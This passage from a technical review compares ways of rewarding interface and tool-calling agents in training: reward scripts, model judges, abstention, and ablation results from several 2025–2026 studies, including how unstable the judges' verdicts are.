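Trainers can resolve some disagreements before training. Wang and colleagues send a task back to the model that wrote its reward script if the script's average score for the strong agent's attempts differs too much from the judge's. For example, the judge might reject a chart that has the right values but no axis labels, while the script accepts it because it checks only the values. Either the script checks too little or the instruction didn't make clear that labels mattered. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about maths, where a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive only if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

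An abstention like VeriCUA's lets the trainer drop an unclear run from training instead of scoring it as a failure. WebArena Verified has no such option. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, a run scores 0 even if a check could not be completed, for example because a file is missing. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where someone can inspect the error and score the run again. In training, it would discourage the agent from repeating a good run because of a broken log.

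### The missing comparison

A search of arXiv found no study that combines these checks in a reward for an interface agent and then removes them one at a time. The nearest experiments on interface agents test other parts of the reward. *LPO* (2025), for example, removes each of two rewards for clicking in the right place.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses the right method on agents that call tools. It retrains a 4-billion-parameter model after removing each of five reward components in turn. Removing the reward for correct arguments lowered the τ²-bench score by 4.2 points but raised the score on a test of multi-step function calls, because the model made calls more aggressively. A study of interface agents would therefore need several measures of success, since removing a safeguard can raise the score on one of them.

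*Agent World Model* (2026) trained agents that call tools with three kinds of verdict: a model judge that read the run, code that checked the database and the final answer, and a judge that read the run and also received the list of database changes. The model with 4 billion parameters scored highest when the judge received the database changes, with 64.5 on a function-calling benchmark and 22.6 on τ²-bench. It scored 55.7 and 14.9 with code alone, and 51.9 and 15.7 with the judge that read only the run. Code alone sometimes rejected good runs because of faults in the environment, which a judge with the same data could allow for.

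This result favours a third arrangement, in which the judge considers the stored data but is not bound by them. This arrangement suits environments with unreliable checks, but the judge's verdicts were not stable. When the researchers had three models each judge 100 runs five times, the reward flipped at rates of 9.2%, 18.0% and 23.7%, whereas a fixed check of the order's record would give the same verdict every time.
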